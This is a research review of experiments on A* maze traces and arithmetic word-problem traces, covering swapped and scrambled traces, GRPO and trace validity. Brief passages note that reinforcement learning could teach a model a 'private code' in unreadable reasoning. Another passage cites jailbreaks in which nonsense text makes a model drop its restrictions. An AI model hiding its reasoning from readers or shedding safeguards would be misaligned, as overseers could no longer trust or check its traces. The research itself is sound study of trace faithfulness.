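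Valmeekam and colleagues also cross-tabulated plan correctness and trace validity, and found both correct plans after invalid traces and incorrect plans after valid ones. Under the final rules, a valid trace should always come with a correct plan, because the validator rejects a plan that differs from its trace. But the published figures imply that this held for only about 97% of the Searchformer-trained model's valid traces, so the program that checks plans and the one that checks traces presumably differ in some detail.

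The Arizona State group found the same pattern in models it had not trained. It ran the validator on Lehnert and colleagues' maze models, which have 15 million to 175 million parameters, and averaged the results over five runs of 6,400 responses each. At every size, a significant number of correct plans followed invalid traces. The group also discovered that some examples (fewer than 1%) in those models' training data had incorrect traces. That is probably too few to explain the result, but the discovery led the group to write its own version of A∗ for the new experiments.

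### How close the connection is

In the earlier version of the paper, Valmeekam and colleagues found "only a loose correlation" between correct traces and correct plans. This understates the connection for mazes of the kind a model was trained on. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson-trained model wrote about 781 responses with a valid trace and a correct plan. If the other 219 responses all had invalid traces, as the validator's rules imply, only 18 of them, or about 8%, ended in a correct plan. The corresponding figure for the Searchformer-trained model on its own kind of maze is about 19%.

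So a correct plan is far more likely after a valid trace than after an invalid one. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a valid trace, which must agree with the plan. But nearly all correct plans on Wilson mazes come after valid traces, which the definition does not require.

The length of the traces makes these results more impressive. Su and colleagues count about 308 lines in an average trace for a 30×30 Searchformer-type maze. If mistakes were independent and a model got 99.93% of its lines right, about 81% of such traces would be entirely valid, which matches the share of valid traces among the Searchformer-trained model's correct plans. The trace for a loop-free maze of the same size can take several thousand tokens. A model could therefore follow the algorithm almost perfectly and still often write invalid traces.

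Not every error affects the route, either. A* explores many dead ends, and if a model wrongly closes a cell in one of them, the rest of the trace may still lead to the goal. A correct plan after such a trace does not show that the model ignored the trace. Showing that would require knowing whether the errors were on the plan's route.

Valmeekam and colleagues still require every step of a trace to be valid because they ask whether end users can read it as a run of A∗, and a single illegal step makes that reading false. By that standard, nearly one in five of the Searchformer-trained model's correct plans come with an invalid trace, even on familiar mazes. This is fair evidence about whether readers can rely on the traces, but weaker evidence about how much the model relies on them.

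In a test of length generalisation, which examines how well a model copes as problems get longer, the share of correct plans with a valid trace fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. Some decline would occur even if the model made mistakes at a constant rate per line, because longer traces have more lines that could be wrong. But a constant rate would explain a decline this large only if the traces became about five times as long. If the traces grew by less than that, the model must also have made more mistakes per line.

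By the end of that range, nearly half of the correct plans followed a trace with at least one error. Either the models could often recover from their mistakes, or they drew on the maze description as well as the trace. The correlation between validity and accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, or even that valid traces cause correct plans. Easy mazes have short traces and short plans, so a model is more likely to get both right.

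### Whether harder mazes get longer traces

Many researchers use the length of a reasoning model's intermediate text to measure how much thinking a problem required. Palod and colleagues measure the difficulty of a maze by the number of operations A∗ needs to solve it, and one can compare that number with the length of a model's trace.

Over all the test sets together, Valmeekam and colleagues found almost no Pearson correlation between how much a model writes and how hard A∗ works on the same maze. A Pearson correlation measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line, and a few extreme values can distort it. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it is 1 if a model always writes more for the maze on which A∗ works harder. The rank correlation was 0.98 in distribution and 0.02 out of distribution.

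The near-zero overall figure therefore combines two different results. On familiar mazes, the length of the model's traces tracked difficulty almost perfectly. The validity results would lead us to expect this, since a model that writes a valid A∗ trace in a loop-free maze has to write roughly as much as A∗ does. On unfamiliar mazes, where the model's traces were mostly invalid, their length was unrelated to difficulty.

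Palod and colleagues attribute the correlation on familiar mazes to approximate recall of the training data rather than computation that adapts to the problem. The test mazes were not in the training data, so the model cannot have recalled them and must have learned some procedure that works on new Wilson mazes. The results on other mazes show that this procedure works on fewer kinds of maze than A∗ does. Su and colleagues found a similar limit in Dualformer, which failed on mazes with few walls.

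The model failed most clearly on 100 grids with no obstacles, where it found a legal plan for only five. Each grid had an outer wall four cells thick around a 22×22 interior, with the start and goal at random positions inside. On some of the easiest grids, the model kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens, although creating and closing all 484 interior cells once takes only 4,840.

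A∗ may search many cells on an empty grid, even though a person could walk straight to the goal. In an example from the paper, the start is (18,11) and the goal is (15,12), four moves away. With no walls between them, every cell in the rectangle they span has the same *f*. A∗ closes all eight cells before it finishes, and its trace has 25 lines. With a more distant goal, the number of tied cells can grow much faster than the length of the plan.

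On empty grids, the model also has to check whether a neighbour is already on a list, which it never had to learn to do. In a loop-free maze, when A∗ closes a cell, the only neighbour it has already reached is the one it came from, so a model can write a correct trace without this check by creating every other free neighbour. In the example, this rule fails at the third "close" line, which closes (18,12). Its neighbour (17,12) is already on the open list, because A∗ created it when it closed (17,11). A model following this rule would create (17,12) again, and on a larger grid such duplicates would multiply rapidly.

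This would explain why the Wilson-trained model did well on Kruskal mazes, failed on both kinds of maze with loops, and wrote such long traces on empty grids. Palod and colleagues plot only the traces' lengths, which isn't enough to confirm the explanation. If the explanation is right, those lengths reflect some kind of computation, but the wrong one for the problem. A simple test would be to count how often the model created the same cell twice.

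Palod and colleagues warn against treating long responses from models such as DeepSeek's R1 as a sign of greater effort. They also argue that methods that shorten traces to make reasoning models more efficient may rest on a flawed premise. The warning is reasonable for unfamiliar problems, where their model wrote the most on some of the simplest grids. The efficiency argument is less convincing, because a shorter response saves computing time whether or not length reflects effort. Their model also learned only by imitating A∗, whereas R1 learned partly through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which can change how long a model writes before it answers.

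## Training on traces taken from other mazes

If a model plans by carrying out the search it writes down, training it on the wrong searches should ruin its plans. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by pairing each training maze with the A∗ trace of a different maze, leaving the problems and plans unchanged. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version of their paper in 2026. An earlier version contains related experiments with other training sets, some of which gave different results.

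### How two mazes exchange traces

We can use the nine-cell maze from the first section and a second maze of the same size, with start (2,0), goal (2,2) and walls at (1,0) and (1,1). In the second maze, A∗ goes straight up the right-hand column, and its trace has six lines: "create 2 0 c0 c2", "close 2 0 c0 c2", "create 2 1 c1 c1", "close 2 1 c1 c1", "create 2 2 c2 c0" and "close 2 2 c2 c0".

| Problem | Trace in the correct-trace data | Trace in the swapped data | Plan in both |
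|---|---|---|---|
| start 0 2, goal 1 0, wall 1 2, wall 2 0 | nine lines, from "create 0 2" to "close 1 0" | six lines, from "create 2 0" to "close 2 2" | (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0) |
| start 2 0, goal 2 2, wall 1 0, wall 1 1 | six lines, from "create 2 0" to "close 2 2" | nine lines, from "create 0 2" to "close 1 0" | (2,0), (2,1), (2,2) |

In the experiment, a program shuffles all the traces at random. The two training sets then contain exactly the same problems, traces and plans, and only the pairing differs. Each swapped trace is still a correct run of A∗, with the right grammar and a typical length. But for a network that has read the maze, it adds no information about the plan:

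*P*(plan | maze, swapped trace) = *P*(plan | maze).

For a given maze, a network that fitted the swapped data perfectly would write the same plan regardless of the trace before it. It would still have to write a trace, because the training loss covers those tokens too. The maze doesn't indicate which trace will follow, so the network can do no better than write a plausible A∗ run on an imaginary maze.

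Both swapped traces fail when replayed on the wrong mazes. In the nine-cell maze, the six-line trace begins by creating (2,0), which is a wall. In the second maze, the nine-line trace begins at (0,2), which is free but is not the start, so it soon closes a cell that a search from (2,0) never put on its open list. Models trained on swapped traces mostly make the same two errors. For the swapped model trained on Wilson mazes, the first error was closing a cell that was not on the open list in 59.4% of responses, creating a wall cell in 30.5%, and writing an unreadable line in 10.1%. None of the swapped models wrote a valid trace for any kind of maze.

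### Results with 500,000 training mazes

On new Wilson mazes, the solution-only model gave a correct plan 10.0% of the time, the correct-trace model 79.9% and the swapped model 83.3%. The 3.4-point gap between the last two is best treated as a tie, because with 1,000 test mazes it has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone, and retraining either model could easily change the gap by more than that. The 73-point gap between the solution-only and swapped models is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

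When the training mazes were Searchformer-style, which have loops, the model trained on swapped traces did better than the one trained on correct traces. The swapped model solved 89.1% of new mazes of that kind, and the correct-trace model solved 56.2%. On drunkard's-walk mazes, which neither had seen in training, the swapped model solved 95.4% and the correct-trace model 62.1%.

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated this comparison with different starting weights, and trained a further swapped model with the traces shuffled differently.

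| Test mazes | Correct-trace: first run / new starting weights | Swapped: first run / new starting weights / new shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8% / 43.3% | 45.8% / 48.5% / 42.8% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% / 44.3% | 51.0% / 54.9% / 49.6% |
| Depth-first search | 19.9% / 20.6% | 29.0% / 30.7% / 28.8% |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1% / 66.3% | 95.4% / 87.8% / 92.5% |
| Searchformer style | 56.2% / 64.9% | 89.1% / 86.8% / 86.4% |

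The swapped models' lead on the two kinds of maze with loops is much larger than the variation between these runs. On Wilson mazes, the lead is not clearly larger than that variation, since the reshuffled model scored slightly below the retrained correct-trace model. The scores also count any legal route to the goal, however long, so a model can score well on mazes with loops without doing the shortest-path search that the traces record.

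### Smaller training sets and Sokoban

The results in the earlier version of the paper are less uniform. The next table compares models on new mazes of the kind they were trained on.

| Training mazes | Solution-only | Correct-trace | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Wilson | 4.0% | 50.1% | 51.6%, or 41.5% with a new shuffle |
| 500,000 Wilson, earlier version | 3.3% | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| 500,000 Wilson, final version | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
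| 50,000 Searchformer style | not given | 47.0% | 23.4% |
| 500,000 Searchformer style, final version | not given | 56.2% | 89.1% |

With 50,000 Searchformer-style training mazes, swapping the traces halved accuracy. The model trained on swapped traces also did far worse than the one trained on correct traces when tested on Wilson mazes (6.8% against 28.5%) and Kruskal mazes (8.6% against 31.7%), although it did better on drunkard's-walk mazes (60.9% against 44.3%). So the relevance of the traces did matter in this case. Relevant traces may help most when training mazes are scarce, as Lehnert and colleagues found when they compared correct traces with none, but this pattern did not appear in models trained on Wilson mazes, which did about equally well with either kind of trace even at 50,000 mazes.

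The size of the swapped models' advantage depends heavily on how well the correct-trace model happened to train. Between the two versions of the paper, the correct-trace score with 500,000 Wilson mazes rose by 48 points and the swapped score by 13. The earlier result alone would suggest that correct traces seriously harm performance. But in all the Wilson runs, models trained with irrelevant traces did far better than models trained without traces.

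Even that does not extend to Sokoban. In the earlier version, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 50,000 puzzles and tested them on puzzles whose plans were longer than the training average. The solution-only model solved 18.1%, the correct-trace model 1.1% and the swapped model 2.3%. They count this as another case in which correct traces did no better than swapped ones, but scores this low are little evidence about whether the content of the traces matters. They show more clearly that writing either kind of trace lowered accuracy. Each line of a Sokoban trace takes 12 tokens, instead of five, to give the positions of the worker and both boxes, and a search usually visits many more states than a maze search does.

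### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with swapped traces for a quarter, half or three quarters of them. They report that accuracy followed a U-shaped curve and was higher when the traces were all correct or all swapped than when they were mixed.

A mixture of matching and mismatched traces is harder for the network to learn from. It can read the plan off a trace that belongs to the maze, but has to work from the maze description when the trace belongs to another maze. The first line is usually enough to tell the two kinds of trace apart, because a correct trace begins by creating the maze's own start cell. But the network has to learn both ways of planning from the same number of examples, whereas with traces of only one kind it can specialise in one.

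The evidence for the U-shaped curve is weaker than this explanation suggests. Models trained on the three mixtures solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of new Wilson mazes, in order of increasing corruption. In the earlier version of the paper, models trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes scored 50.1% with wholly correct traces and 51.6% with wholly swapped traces, both lower than any of the mixtures. Those models had slightly shorter training, but if their scores were used as the two ends of the curve, it would be an inverted U.

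Accuracy also depended little on trace validity in the mixtures. Of the correct plans on Wilson mazes, 84.9% followed a valid trace when a quarter of the training traces were swapped and 30.3% did when three quarters were, but accuracy differed by less than five percentage points between the two mixtures.

### How GRPO assigns credit

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the form of outcome-based reinforcement learning described in the first section. For each maze, the model writes a group of *G* responses, and response *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if its plan is correct and 0 if not. The method converts each reward into an advantage:

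*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The full method also limits how much one update can change the model. A group of four responses is enough to show how this affects the traces.

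| Response | Trace | Plan | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | valid | correct | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | belongs to another maze | correct | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | valid except for one unreadable line | runs into a wall | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | legal search that reaches the goal | differs from the trace and runs into a wall | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the irrelevant lines of response 2 exactly as much as the valid lines of response 1, and discourages the legal search in response 4 as much as the broken one in response 3. If only one of the four plans had been correct, its advantage would have been about 1.73 and the others' −0.58. If all four had been correct, every reward would have equaled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from the maze.

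GRPO therefore reinforces valid traces over invalid ones only to the extent that they lead to correct plans more often. When both lead to correct plans equally often, the share of valid traces can drift up or down.

### Accuracy rises, validity goes either way

Plan accuracy rose for every model, but how validity changed depended on the training data. For the correct-trace model trained on Wilson mazes, the share of error-free responses over all five test sets rose from 42.6% to 47.8% by the last checkpoint. For the one trained on Searchformer-style mazes, it rose from 39.7% to 41.8% and then fell to 32.8%.

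The decline was steepest on the second model's own kind of maze. Before GRPO, 81.1% of its correct plans on Searchformer-style mazes followed a valid trace, and afterwards only 43.4% did. The share of all responses with both a correct plan and a valid trace also seems to have fallen, though perhaps only a little. It was about 45.6% before GRPO (81.1% of the 56.2% with correct plans) and at most 43.4% afterwards, even if every plan was correct. The decline therefore doesn't seem to come only from the model adding correct plans after invalid traces.

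This model's errors also changed in type. Unreadable lines fell from 31.1% to 21.7%, while traces in which a cell was closed without ever being on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. The model may have begun leaving out "create" lines, which would make a trace shorter and easier to finish. Counting the missing lines and measuring the length of the traces would show whether it did. Such omissions need not do any harm, since the maze models that Su and colleagues trained on shortened traces planned better than those trained on complete ones.

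The published figures allow a comparison of both measures of validity for the mixtures. The table gives results on Wilson mazes before GRPO and at the last checkpoint. The last column is the product of the other two results.

| Share of training traces swapped | Plan accuracy | Correct plans with a valid trace | All responses with a correct plan and a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% | 55% → 76% |
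| one half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% | 50% → 65% |
| three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% | 18% → 12% |

Valmeekam and colleagues write that GRPO reduced trace validity in most of these cases. On Wilson mazes, it lowered the share of correct plans that had valid traces in two of the three models. One of the two, the half-swapped model, wrote more valid traces after GRPO than before, and its share fell only because it gained even more correct plans with invalid traces.

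The model with three quarters of its traces swapped shows most clearly that accuracy can rise while trace validity falls. During GRPO, it went from the lowest accuracy of the three models to the highest, while writing fewer valid traces. Almost all of the improvement came in responses with invalid traces. If every valid trace came with a correct plan, as the validator's rules require, then this model planned correctly after about 51% of its invalid traces before GRPO and about 90% afterwards.

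### Why irrelevant traces might help

Any explanation has to account for two facts. On Wilson mazes, models trained on swapped traces do much better than models trained without traces. In some experiments, they also do much better than models trained on correct traces.

Extra computation could account for the advantage over no traces. A trace for a Wilson maze adds thousands of positions at which to compute, and in theory even meaningless filler tokens can help with finding a route, up to a point. There is also direct evidence that a large model does relevant computation at such positions. *Reading Between the Dots* decoded DeepSeek V3's internal vectors at filler dots into lists of likely tokens. In a one-fact task with ten dots, a second language model's first guess from these lists was right for 74.6% of 350 examples, compared with 0.6% when it was given the list from another example.

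A network given extra tokens does not always learn to compute with them. Pfau and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on dots alone did no better than one without dots. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) reports a similar failure in a pretrained language model fine-tuned on reasoning traces in which filler replaced 25% to 90% of the text. With 1,024 filler tokens between question and answer, the standard model's accuracy fell by 1.7 points. A modified version, which carries an internal state forward from each position to the next, gained 10.3 points, but the gain disappeared when the experimenters set that state to zero at the filler positions. Each model was trained only once, and the tests did not involve mazes, but the comparison suggests that extra positions help a standard transformer little when the task requires sequential steps. If extra positions are what helped the maze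 models trained on swapped traces, those models learned to use them without the special training that the small 3SUM network needed.

Swapped traces may instead help during training, by teaching the network about mazes in general. An A∗ run on an unseen maze still shows which coordinates are neighbours, how distances grow along a route and how a search moves through the corridors of a Wilson maze. The network could learn these regularities and apply them to the maze it has to solve. Two results fit this idea. Training on traces gave Su and colleagues' Dualformer most of its advantage even when it wrote no trace, although its traces did belong to the right mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on plans alone, and it solved nearly all the Wilson mazes, so a network that starts with more general skills may not need the traces. Qwen3-8B is also about 20 times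 larger, which may explain its success instead.

Correct traces may also help by breaking the difficult first move of a plan into smaller steps. A swapped trace can't do this because it contains nothing about the route through the current maze. The swapped model therefore has the same difficult first move to predict as the solution-only model, and the same shortcut is available for the later moves. It still learns to plan, which is a problem for any explanation that relies on the shortcut alone.

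A related suggestion is that a long stretch of irrelevant text between maze and plan may act as regularisation, which is anything in training that discourages a network from memorising its examples. If memorising were the solution-only model's main problem, though, more mazes should have helped. In the earlier version of the paper, raising the number of training mazes from 50,000 to 500,000 left its accuracy on Wilson mazes at 3% to 4%.

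A consistent format might matter too. Swapped responses all have the same layout, and their plans are always independent of the traces. This consistency would explain why mixtures do worse, if they do, but not how the network plans once it has learned to ignore the trace.

### Why correct traces might do worse

None of these explanations shows why irrelevant traces would work better than relevant ones. The most likely reason is that correct traces are hard to complete. A model trained on correct traces has to reproduce a long, exact computation on the given maze, and once it makes a mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text it never saw in training. A model trained on swapped traces can continue any trace it has started, because what comes next doesn't have to fit any particular maze.

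When trained on Wilson mazes, the correct-trace model produced an unreadable line in 35.8% of its responses, compared with 10.1% for the swapped model. After training on Searchformer-style mazes, the figures were 31.1% and 4.5%. Both models in each pair learned the same grammar from the same traces, so the difficulty of the format itself cannot explain the correct-trace models' higher error rates.

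Unreadable traces could explain the swapped model's entire lead after Searchformer-style training. Averaged over the five test sets, plan accuracy was 44.7% for the correct-trace model and 62.1% for the swapped one. If no response with an unreadable line ended in a correct plan, correct plans would make up about 65% of the readable responses from each model. That assumption is probably too strong, and mazes with readable traces may be easier than the rest. Still, the correct-trace model may be no worse at planning when it finishes its trace.

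The same idea explains why swapped models solve more unfamiliar mazes. After training on 50,000 Wilson mazes, the correct-trace model solved 2.5% of drunkard's-walk mazes, while the swapped model solved 26.0%, or 31.3% with a new shuffle. A correct-trace model has to search the unfamiliar maze, where the procedure it learned may fail. A swapped model can write its usual kind of trace, and only its plan has to fit the new maze.

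If this is right, the swapped results contain evidence that correct-trace models do use their traces. On Searchformer-style mazes, when the correct-trace model produced an invalid trace, its plan was right only about one time in five. The swapped model's traces were always invalid, yet its plans were right 89.1% of the time. Maze difficulty cannot explain most of this difference, although harder mazes do make errors in both trace and plan more likely. The correct-trace model failed on 438 of 1,000 mazes and the swapped model on 109, so if both were tested on the same mazes, the swapped model solved at least 329 that the correct-trace model did not. The architecture can evidently solve those mazes without a valid trace, but the correct-trace model had apparently learned to depend on its trace and failed when the trace was wrong.

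### The missing controls

Swapping removes the connection between trace and maze but changes nothing else about the traces. It therefore tests well whether traces have to be relevant, but does little to explain why irrelevant traces help. Three further training conditions would separate the effect of extra computation from that of general learning, but Valmeekam and colleagues do not report them.

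| Training condition | Expected result if extra positions explain the benefit | Expected result if learning from A∗ runs explains it |
|---|---|---|
| dots of the same length in place of each trace | accuracy stays high | accuracy falls towards the solution-only level |
| the same A∗ trace for every maze | accuracy stays high | accuracy falls, because one trace soon has nothing more to teach |
| swapped traces, with some examples that have no trace, tested without a trace | accuracy falls | accuracy stays high |

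Training for the last condition must include some examples without traces, as Dualformer's did. Otherwise, a model that has always written a trace before its plan might fail only because it was stopped early. Both explanations could be partly right, in which case all three conditions should give intermediate scores.

Replacing a model's trace at test time with one from another maze would show whether the model uses its trace. The replacement should not affect a model trained on swapped traces, since its training gave it no reason to use them. A model trained on correct traces should do much worse if it depends on its trace, as its failures suggest it does.

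The closest published control uses arithmetic word problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained one model on traces from randomly chosen problems and another on traces from problems that needed the same number of operations. The models answered 81.7% and 81.4% of new problems correctly, respectively, so matching the trace's length to the problem's difficulty made almost no difference. This rules out one way a swapped trace might still be informative, but it does not show whether dots would have worked as well.

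### Intermediate tokens as additions to the prompt

The maze results support the careful version of Valmeekam and colleagues' conclusion, that traces can improve a model's plans without having a meaning that a reader could rely on. They do not show that the content of traces never matters, because the model trained on 50,000 Searchformer-style mazes performed much worse when its traces were swapped.

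In the earlier version of the paper, Valmeekam and colleagues also speculate about why intermediate tokens help. For a task *T*, they suppose, there is some additional text *PA*, a "prompt augmentation", that makes the model more likely to solve it:

*P*(the model solves *T*, given *T* + *PA*) > *P*(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone).

A model that writes intermediate tokens would then be producing its own addition to the prompt, *PA* = *f*(*T*, model), and training would consist of finding a good function *f*. The addition need not be readable. As support, the paper cites research on jailbreaks, in which adding apparent nonsense to a prompt causes a language model to drop its restrictions. It concludes that developers who only want higher accuracy may reduce it by insisting on readable traces.

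The inequality mostly restates the observation that intermediate tokens help. It compares one model with and without the added text, whereas the maze results compare two networks trained differently. If the swapped model plans better because it was trained on traces, the inequality could be false for that model, because it might plan just as well with no trace.

The proposal fits reinforcement learning better than it fits training on swapped traces. The function *f* is supposed to choose an addition that suits the task, but random swapping gives a model no reason to prefer one trace over another for a given maze. GRPO does give it a reason, because it reinforces whatever text came before a correct plan. The model could therefore learn a private code in which certain imaginary searches help with certain mazes. Exchanging the traces of two mazes at test time would reveal such a code, because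 both plans should get worse. If neither plan got worse, the model would be adding much the same thing to every prompt.

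## Swapped and scrambled traces in arithmetic word problems

Traces from unrelated problems preserved most of the benefit of correct traces in mazes, but Puduppully and colleagues found them slightly worse than no trace at all in arithmetic word problems. They used iGSM, a program from *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) that generates problems like those in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics questions. The program records how each quantity in a problem depends on the others, so a checker can check each step of a model's written solution, as the validator does for mazes.

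### A problem about manatees

An example from Puduppully and colleagues gives four facts in random order. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each estuary has two walruses. Each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has.

| Quantity | Name in the trace | Calculation | Where the rule comes from |
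|---|---|---|---|
| ilea per manatee | w | 18 | stated |
| manatees per salt marsh | A | 3 + w = 21 | stated |
| salivary glands per manatee | Q | A = 21 | stated |
| organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 39, which becomes 16 | implied |
| organs per salt marsh | z | A × m = 336, which becomes 14 | implied |

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. This keeps the numbers small, so the difficulty lies in finding the right steps. The problem text doesn't include the facts that ilea and salivary glands are organs or that the marsh's total is a product, so a model has to learn such rules from other problems.

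The dependency graph has an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed directly from it. In this example, the five quantities in the table form a single chain, and the walruses are not connected to it. A training trace computes only the quantities the question depends on, each after its inputs. The difficulty of a problem is the number of operations in this computation. Stating or copying a number counts as one operation, and so does each addition, subtraction or multiplication of two numbers. The manatee problem has five operations.

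A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

1. Every name it uses has a definition earlier in the trace.
2. Each definition uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Suppose a model computes the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w. The result is still 16, because A and Q are both 21, but the trace fails the second check. However, the checker does not test which operation combines the inputs. Subtracting the ilea from the salivary glands to get 3 would pass, so a trace can count as valid and still lead to a wrong answer.

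Puduppully and colleagues followed the training recipe of Ye and colleagues. Each model uses a version of the GPT-2 architecture with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and starts from random weights. The program generates new problems throughout training. It sets the number of operations in each problem to the smaller of two random numbers between 1 and 15, so short problems are common. The tests include longer problems, with up to 23 operations, and use 4,096 problems at each level.

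### What the original study concluded

Ye and colleagues had used the same kind of problem to argue that language models learn to reason and plan. They counted a problem as solved only if every written step was correct. Their model solved 99.1% of problems with 15 operations and 76.8% of those with 23, although it had never seen a solution as long as 23 operations in training. Problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion different solution patterns, too many for a model of this size to memorise.

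Ye and colleagues argue that their model plans ahead, based on how short its solutions are. A model could compute every quantity it can until it reaches the one in the question, which they call a "level-0" skill. Theirs almost never computed an unnecessary quantity, which they call "level-1". This requires it to identify which quantities the answer depends on before it writes the first step. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors also suggested that it does this. At the end of the question, they could predict whether a given quantity was necessary with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations.

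### Traces from other problems

Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on correct traces, one on traces from other problems chosen at random, and one on answers alone. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

| Operations | Correct-trace | Solution-only | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| 7 | 100.0% | 94.4% | 82.3% |
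| 9 | 100.0% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 18.0% | 16.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| training mixture, 1 to 15 | 100.0% | 87.6% | 81.7% |

The swapped model scored 81.7% on the training mixture without ever writing a valid trace. But about 72% of those problems have seven operations or fewer, and the solution-only model did better on these shorter problems with no trace. At 15 operations, correct traces raise accuracy by 74 points, while swapped traces don't raise it at all.

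On problems beyond the training range, the solution-only and swapped models do little better than a program that always answers 0. That program would be right about 15% of the time, because multiplying by zero gives zero and the result carries through to later steps.

The swapped model's traces may contain almost no information. The paper prints two of the model's responses, one to a question about sharks' bones and the other to a question about the animals in a newt enclosure. Both traces define the same three quantities about canned food, in the same order. This is unsurprising after training on randomly swapped traces, because the model always wrote its most likely next token in these tests.

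If the swapped model also writes such short traces for long problems, it gets few extra positions at which to compute. The version trained on traces with as many operations as the problem should write longer traces for longer problems. It still answered only 19.2% of 15-operation problems correctly, so a longer irrelevant trace apparently did not help either.

The swapped model may have done worse than the solution-only model because of how the two were trained. The original recipe fills each 768-token window with several problems. If Puduppully and colleagues did the same, more problems fit into a window without traces, so the solution-only model was trained on more problems in the same number of steps. More of its training also went to predicting answers, whereas much of the swapped model's training went to traces that carry no information about the answers.

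### Scrambling the first steps

In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues kept each trace with its own problem but shuffled together all the tokens in the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its sentences. In the manatee problem, the 30% setting scrambles the first two sentences into a string that begins "='s Man. 21. w 18; 3" and leaves the last three intact. Because the shuffled part always ends at the end of a sentence, the 10% setting actually shuffles 21% of the tokens.

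| Sentences scrambled | Tokens scrambled | Training mixture | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| first 10% | 21% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| first 30% | 29% | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| first 50% | 45% | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| first 75% | 61% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| all | 100% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
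| no trace | | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

With 10% scrambled, the model is as accurate as the correct-trace model at every level. With 30% scrambled, it answers 74.9% of problems with 15 operations correctly, three times as many as the solution-only model. None of these models ever wrote a valid trace, which is expected because they learned to begin with a scrambled block and the checker rejects any trace it cannot parse.

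One printed response, to a problem about shops in city districts, shows how a model can continue correctly after a scrambled block. The first readable sentence after the block correctly gives the value of a quantity B as 13, but the block contains no definition of B. The calculation uses arithmetic modulo 23. Adding 15 to the 22 given in the problem makes 37, which reduces to 14, and adding 22 to 14 makes 36, which reduces to 13. All four results appear in the block, but out of order and with nothing to show what they refer to. The model had evidently done this part of the calculation, and the rest of its solution was correct.

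In another response, the model used 5 where it needed 19. Both numbers appear in its block. All its later arithmetic was right, but because of this mistake it answered 19 instead of 10.

These results support the claim that a model can do useful computation that a reader cannot follow in the trace. But in the 10% and 30% settings, most of the trace remains readable, and the readable sentences still carry results from one step to the next. The scrambled part covers only the first few steps. In a 15-operation problem, 29% of the tokens corresponds to roughly four or five operations, and the solution-only model solves 98.2% of five-operation problems without writing any intermediate steps. The network may therefore compute the early values internally and use the readable sentences for the rest.

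In that case, the scrambled tokens might do little. An experimenter could test this by stopping the model after its block, changing 13 to another number, and letting it continue. The model would be taking its result from the block if the next sentence used the new number, and from its internal computation if the sentence still used 13.

The results with heavier scrambling show how much the readable part of a trace matters. Wholly scrambled traces gave worse results than no trace, even though they contained all the right numbers. With 75% scrambling, the models mostly failed to finish their responses to problems beyond the training range.

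### Valid traces become rarer on longer problems

The correct-trace model was trained only on valid traces, and on familiar problems it nearly always wrote valid ones. The share of its correct answers that came with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. In mazes, too, correct plans came with valid traces less often as the traces got longer.

| Operations | Valid trace, right answer | Valid trace, wrong answer | Invalid trace, right answer | Invalid trace, wrong answer |
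|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,027 | 20 | 20 | 29 |
| 20 | 3,154 | 132 | 256 | 554 |
| 23 | 1,626 | 109 | 750 | 1,611 |

Trace validity is still a good predictor of a correct answer. At 23 operations, the model answered correctly after 94% of its valid traces and 32% of its invalid ones. By contrast, maze models trained on swapped traces often produced correct plans even though their traces were always invalid.

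The errors also suggest that the model uses its trace. Of the 750 correct answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 377 had a trace that used the wrong inputs in some step but passed every other check. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or gave the same result, as in the A + w example. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. So in most of these cases, the written arithmetic leads to the right answer even though it isn't a correct derivation, and the model need not have found the answer some other way.

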